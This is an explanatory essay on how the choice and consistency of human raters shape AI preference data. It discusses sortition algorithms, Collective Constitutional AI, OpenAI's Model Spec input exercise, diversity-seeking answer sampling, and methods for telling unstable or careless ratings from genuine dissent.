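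The choice of benchmark also limits the conclusion. A group of Americans chosen to be roughly representative wrote the constitution, so a model scores higher when it agrees with the American public. That suits a product meant for Americans, but it cannot show that a panel matched to the United States makes a better model for Mexicans or Kenyans. A model that learned from PRISM's Mexican raters could score lower as a result. Votes determined what went into the constitution, so a model could also score well and still serve American minorities badly.

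### What quotas on single traits leave open

The quotas covered each attribute separately and, like PRISM's, did not control combinations of attributes. Organisers can add quotas for combinations, but seven attributes with three categories each produce 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, far more than the 145 seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that the number of such quotas can grow exponentially until no panel meets them all, and suggests setting them for a few important combinations, such as gender with race.

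LEXIMIN can create a pattern that the pool did not have. Among the 16 volunteers in the table above, 75 per cent of the men and 75 per cent of the women are graduates. If a developer used LEXIMIN's chances as Soft Panel weights, graduates would have 75 per cent of the men's weight but only 25 per cent of the women's. The weighted pool would meet both quotas but suggest a large difference in education between the sexes. Raking would give graduates 50 per cent of the weight in each sex. LEXIMIN is designed to be fair to the volunteers, so a developer estimating what a population thinks may do better with weights designed for that purpose.

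*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that the problem also occurs in practice, drawing on 86 real selection problems collected from assembly organisers. In the 39 that could be compared fully, LEXIMIN's panels contained about 10 per cent fewer distinct combinations of traits than panels drawn evenly from all the valid ones. They were also less likely to be balanced on a trait for which LEXIMIN had been given no quota. Most of the loss of variety seems to come from LEXIMIN's search method, which uses only a few of the available panels. Spreading the lottery over many more panels, while keeping each person's chance of selection the same as under LEXIMIN, restored nearly all of the variety.

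That repair would help Hard Panel, which depends on which panel is drawn, but would not change Soft Panel, which uses only the individual chances of selection. Drawing evenly from all valid panels would change both but would be less fair. Across 47 selections, the lowest individual chance of selection averaged 3.4 per cent with even drawing and 8 per cent under LEXIMIN.

Paid raters would also have a reason to lie, since a seat on a rater panel could be someone's job, while a seat in an assembly brings influence and perhaps a modest payment. De Azevedo and Gölz cite a proof that, as the pool grows, dishonest volunteers can raise their chance of selection under LEXIMIN almost to certainty by misreporting their traits. In the pool of 16, a graduate man who posed as a woman without a degree would raise his chance from 8 to 36 per cent. Soft Panel removes the competition for seats, but an impostor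 in a scarce group still receives a large weight.

### Asking a panel about the rules

A developer can also ask a panel what rules a model should follow, instead of asking it to judge thousands of answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI makes this possible by having an AI system compare a model's answers using written principles. The AI system's choices replace many of the raters' comparisons, so a panel that writes the principles can influence far more answers than its members could read. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written principles are also easier for the public to understand and oversee than traditional training methods.

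The Project, a non-profit organisation, ran this exercise with Anthropic in 2023 and produced the constitution that Sana and colleagues used as their benchmark. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the participants as about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. They could vote on proposed rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform for gathering opinions from large groups. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so on average each participant voted on about 38 statements, or 3 per cent of the total.

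Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and compared it with a model trained on the company's own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. The exercise had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. The company added one principle from it, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

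OpenAI started with people's rankings of answers and worked back to rules for its models. Its Model Spec, the public document on how those models should behave, is so long that few people would read it all. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers to between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices. All had to be able to read English. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

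OpenAI's researchers and AI systems turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went through the company's internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rule on political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for consenting adults or political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI explained that reviewers had to consider risks that participants judging single answers would not see, such as mass political manipulation. This concern is reasonable, but it also means that the participants supplied evidence, in Coyne's sense, and had no authority. OpenAI also did not ask them whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

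The Model Spec exercise also recorded participants' reasons in a form that developers can use. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same people rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt and could write their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. In a later test with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time.

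Making the criteria compatible removes some of the disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary, and another was to include the Islamic context. The short version left out both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views in their pool, so a developer who trained on it could lose minority opinions that a diverse panel had supplied.

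In a citizens' assembly, the people who wrote those two criteria could have questioned each other and perhaps agreed on a third. Anthropic's participants could at least vote on one another's statements, but OpenAI's never saw the criteria other people wrote.

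## What recruitment cannot fix: the options shown and unstable answers

Raters can choose only among the answers a company shows them. The people who helped OpenAI revise its Model Spec ranked four answers to each prompt, and a better-chosen group would have had the same four options. Raters may also choose without having a settled view, and so would answer differently if asked again.

### Many values, few kinds of answer

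*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared what people want from chatbots with what chatbots offer. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to national figures for age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also for race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers chose the other three by hand to express two opposed values and a balance between them.

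Most of the opposed values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in worldwide surveys. Traditional values stress religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and individual autonomy. Survival values put economic and physical security first, while self-expression values favour tolerance and a say in public decisions. A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented.

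People's average scores varied widely within every country but looked similar across countries, perhaps because the requests were about everyday matters. Quotas by country would therefore have captured little of this variation.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models available in early 2025, and GPT-4o scored the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their scores matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. That figure leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent, so it does not mean that the other 59 per cent disliked the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues excluded those choices because the default usually leaned the same way as the models, which gave that side two of the four options.

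### Why more raters would not reveal the missing preference

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Only some people would want comfort that draws on their faith. If all the answers shown are secular, a religious rater will still pick one, perhaps because it is shorter, and the data will show a preference for short answers.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows what goes wrong. Let x be 1 if an answer offers religious comfort and 0 if it does not, let w be how much raters value that comfort, and let q stand for everything else they like about the answer. The reward is then w × x + q, and the gap between two answers is

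r(A) − r(B) = w × (x_A − x_B) + q(A) − q(B)

If neither answer is religious, w disappears from the formula, so a developer could hire a million raters who perfectly match the population and still learn nothing about w.

Developers usually draw the candidate answers independently from one or more models, with some randomness in the choice of words. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time, on average, and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4 per cent, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15, and a rater would have to read 23 answers for a 60 per cent chance of seeing one. Making the choice of words more random did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers.

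### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes a second of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" in a single reply, so it could make each one differ from those before it. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30 to 53 per cent.

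To test whether this helps a model learn, the team took the prompts that PRISM's participants wrote and paired them with three kinds of candidate answers. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always preferred the answer closest to one chosen value. The team trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original. A score of 50 per cent means training made no difference. The table gives the results for a model with 8 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

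| Value the model had to learn | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The team tried three training methods on two sizes of model for each of the four values. Negatively correlated answers gave the best result in all 24 cases, scoring 55 to 96 per cent, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for PRISM's original answers. Showing a model ten examples without training it was less reliable. With that method, the smaller model did worse on survival values with the negatively correlated answers (43 per cent) than with PRISM's (49 per cent).

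Because the artificial rater was always consistent, the poor results with PRISM's answers cannot be due to who the raters were. The experiment is weaker evidence that the new method would capture what real people want. It tested only two dimensions of value, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the model that writes the answers also determines which values count as diverse.

### The Community Alignment dataset

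The team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. The conversations are in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three negatively correlated answers and a default one. They explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons.

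For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so a developer can see how much they disagree. PRISM's participants, by contrast, wrote their own prompts.

The YouGov survey had nationally representative samples, but this dataset did not. A data-labelling company recruited the dataset's raters and missed several of its targets. In India, 69 per cent of the raters were men. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. All raters had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors read the explanations in English. In the American group, only 8 per cent had no education beyond secondary school.

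The team then used Flanigan and colleagues' selection algorithm for citizens' assemblies to pick 2,215 raters whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity was close to the targets. The team could not also balance education, and it warns users not to treat this subset as fully representative.

### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Better options do not help if raters have no real preference between them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave different answers when interviewers repeated the same political questions months later. He concluded that they had no opinion on the subject and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

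Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contains many of them. They place ratings on a spectrum from those that reveal nothing about a person's values to those that reveal a good deal. The examples in the table are scores that one PRISM participant gave to the same answer on different occasions.

| Kind of rating | Example | Suggested treatment |
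|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the task or the screen | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
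| Genuine preference, sometimes not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

They suggest that developers check whether raters answer consistently by showing them the same item again later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the answers, or comparing a rater's scores on several items that involve the same value. None of these checks would reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, since both could answer consistently. Interviews with raters might reveal this difference.

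In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which a participant gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. It classed 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These labels are questionable because participants rated answers side by side. A rater might reasonably score a plain greeting high next to three clumsy ones and low next to three warm ones. The scores would then differ because the other options did, even though the rater's preference was stable.

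The team's second dataset avoids this problem. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people recruited on Prolific each scored 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of requests they judged to mean the same thing, and 16.7 per cent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

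### Removing the less consistent raters

To see whether such inconsistency matters, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance in random groups of the same size from all the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half.

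The paper's abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The paper's details support smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. To set the labels, the team repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Using only the consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 per cent, and using only the inconsistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6 per cent appears to come from adding the two counts. Even 11 per cent may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

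The ratio is also a flawed test of reliability because it compares scores for different requests, and PluriHarms includes mild and severe requests on similar subjects. Someone who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a plan for stalking will have a higher ratio than someone who gives 80 to every request about privacy. The "inconsistent" raters may therefore include people who made finer distinctions, which could also explain why their average scores were lower.

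Filtering would probably not have changed the pool's demographics much. In a model covering 97 of the raters, no trait, including age, race, education, income and politics, predicted the ratio at the 5 per cent significance level. Women had slightly higher ratios than men, but chance could explain the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that small effects remain possible.

Removing these raters would still change the pool's opinions, because they were more permissive, and a model trained on the filtered data would be stricter. That would be an improvement if the permissive raters were careless. But if they sincerely saw less harm, the developer would have removed a point of view, much as OpenAI did when it screened applicants for agreement with its staff. Asking the same people to score the same requests again would help distinguish these cases.

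Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even with 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a developer should hesitate to dismiss a rater on that evidence alone. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so repeating 5 per cent of them would give about three repeats, well below the recommended minimum of 15.

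### Telling dissent from spam

Developers more often look for bad raters by checking who disagrees with the rest. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on data in which earlier researchers had identified careless or dishonest raters. The DICES-350 team had identified and removed 19 such raters, and a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had 40 among its 207 participants.

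The methods often removed honest dissenters instead of bad raters. In DICES-350, two of the three methods did better than keeping everyone when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent of raters. In the Mechanical Turk survey, none of them ever did better than keeping everyone. Once a method removed more than about 5 per cent of raters, the average label moved further from the honest raters' average, even though 15 to 19 per cent of the people in these datasets were bad raters.

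The methods did badly partly because they are designed for spammers who answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to keep giving the same answer. Someone who clicks "safe" every time would also get a perfect score on a test that repeats items. Repeated items protect a dissenter with stable views, but a developer therefore also needs some items with an undisputed answer to catch people who are not reading.

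*NUTMEG* (2025) describes another approach, which estimates a separate correct label for each subpopulation while allowing for spam in all of them. Standard models could mistake systematic disagreement for poor work. In simulations, *NUTMEG*'s method recovered the minority's labels even when the minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. The method needs enough minority raters on each item, so developers still have to recruit them.

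### Sampling error and measurement error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the influences on a single label:

- the interpretation of the item that people broadly share
- the rater's own settled interpretation
- the item's difficulty or ambiguity
- the rater's general tendency, such as strictness
- passing influences, such as tiredness

They tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and two months later they reviewed their own and one another's labels. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, partly because the researchers had identified ambiguity from the pattern of labels. But the odds that people rejected their own earlier label were about a third lower on ambiguous items. With only four labellers,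 the study shows that the method can work, but not how common it is for people to disagree with one another and stand by their own labels.

Chew and colleagues model how people answer and leave the question of who answers to later work. The two can be added together. If a person's "view" is what they would say after careful thought about a clear question, then

pool's average answer − population's average view = (pool's average view − population's average view) + (pool's average answer − pool's average view)

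The first bracket is sampling error, including any bias from who volunteers, and the second is measurement error. Quotas and weights can reduce sampling error, and clearer questions and repeated items can reduce measurement error.

Removing inconsistent raters can reduce measurement error but make the pool less representative. Suppose half of a population finds an answer harmful, but only 45 per cent of the pool does. Confusing wording adds 8 points, so the developer records 53 per cent. Removing inconsistent raters cuts the effect of the wording to 2 points, but 60 per cent of the remaining raters find the answer harmful, so the developer records 62 per cent. The estimate is now off by 12 points instead of 3.

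### How surveys, trials and courts control the question

Survey researchers have long known that wording changes answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones. *Annotation Sensitivity* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 917 raters to different screen layouts. Raters labelled 26.8 per cent of tweets as hate speech when one screen asked about both hate speech and offensive language, and 33.5 per cent when they first judged every tweet for hate speech alone. Because assignment was random, better recruitment would not have removed the difference.

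Surveys often let people say "don't know", and many American election ballots have a line for writing in a name. A developer could likewise let raters declare a tie or describe the answer they wanted. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues let participants write their own answer if none of those offered suited them, then used the results to decide which values to test in the main survey.

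In a drug trial, the protocol defines the main outcome, such as death within two years, before the first patient enrols. A clear outcome leaves little room for a doctor's impressions, but the instrument can still be wrong, as pulse oximeters were for some Black patients. Enrolling more Black patients would reveal that error, but only a better device or a blood test would correct it. Developers can define factual accuracy just as firmly. They have more trouble with "helpful" or "harmful", because a strict definition would replace the raters' judgment with the developers' own.

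Courts control what jurors consider. The judge explains the law, and each side presents evidence and can challenge the other's. The verdicts jurors can choose from matter too. In *Beck v. Alabama* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because state law had stopped the jury from considering a lesser offence that the evidence supported. Jurors who thought the defendant guilty of a serious crime had to choose between convicting him of a capital one and letting him go. A defence lawyer can ask the judge to put the lesser offence to the jury. Nobody makes that request for raters, so the developer has to look for missing answers itself.
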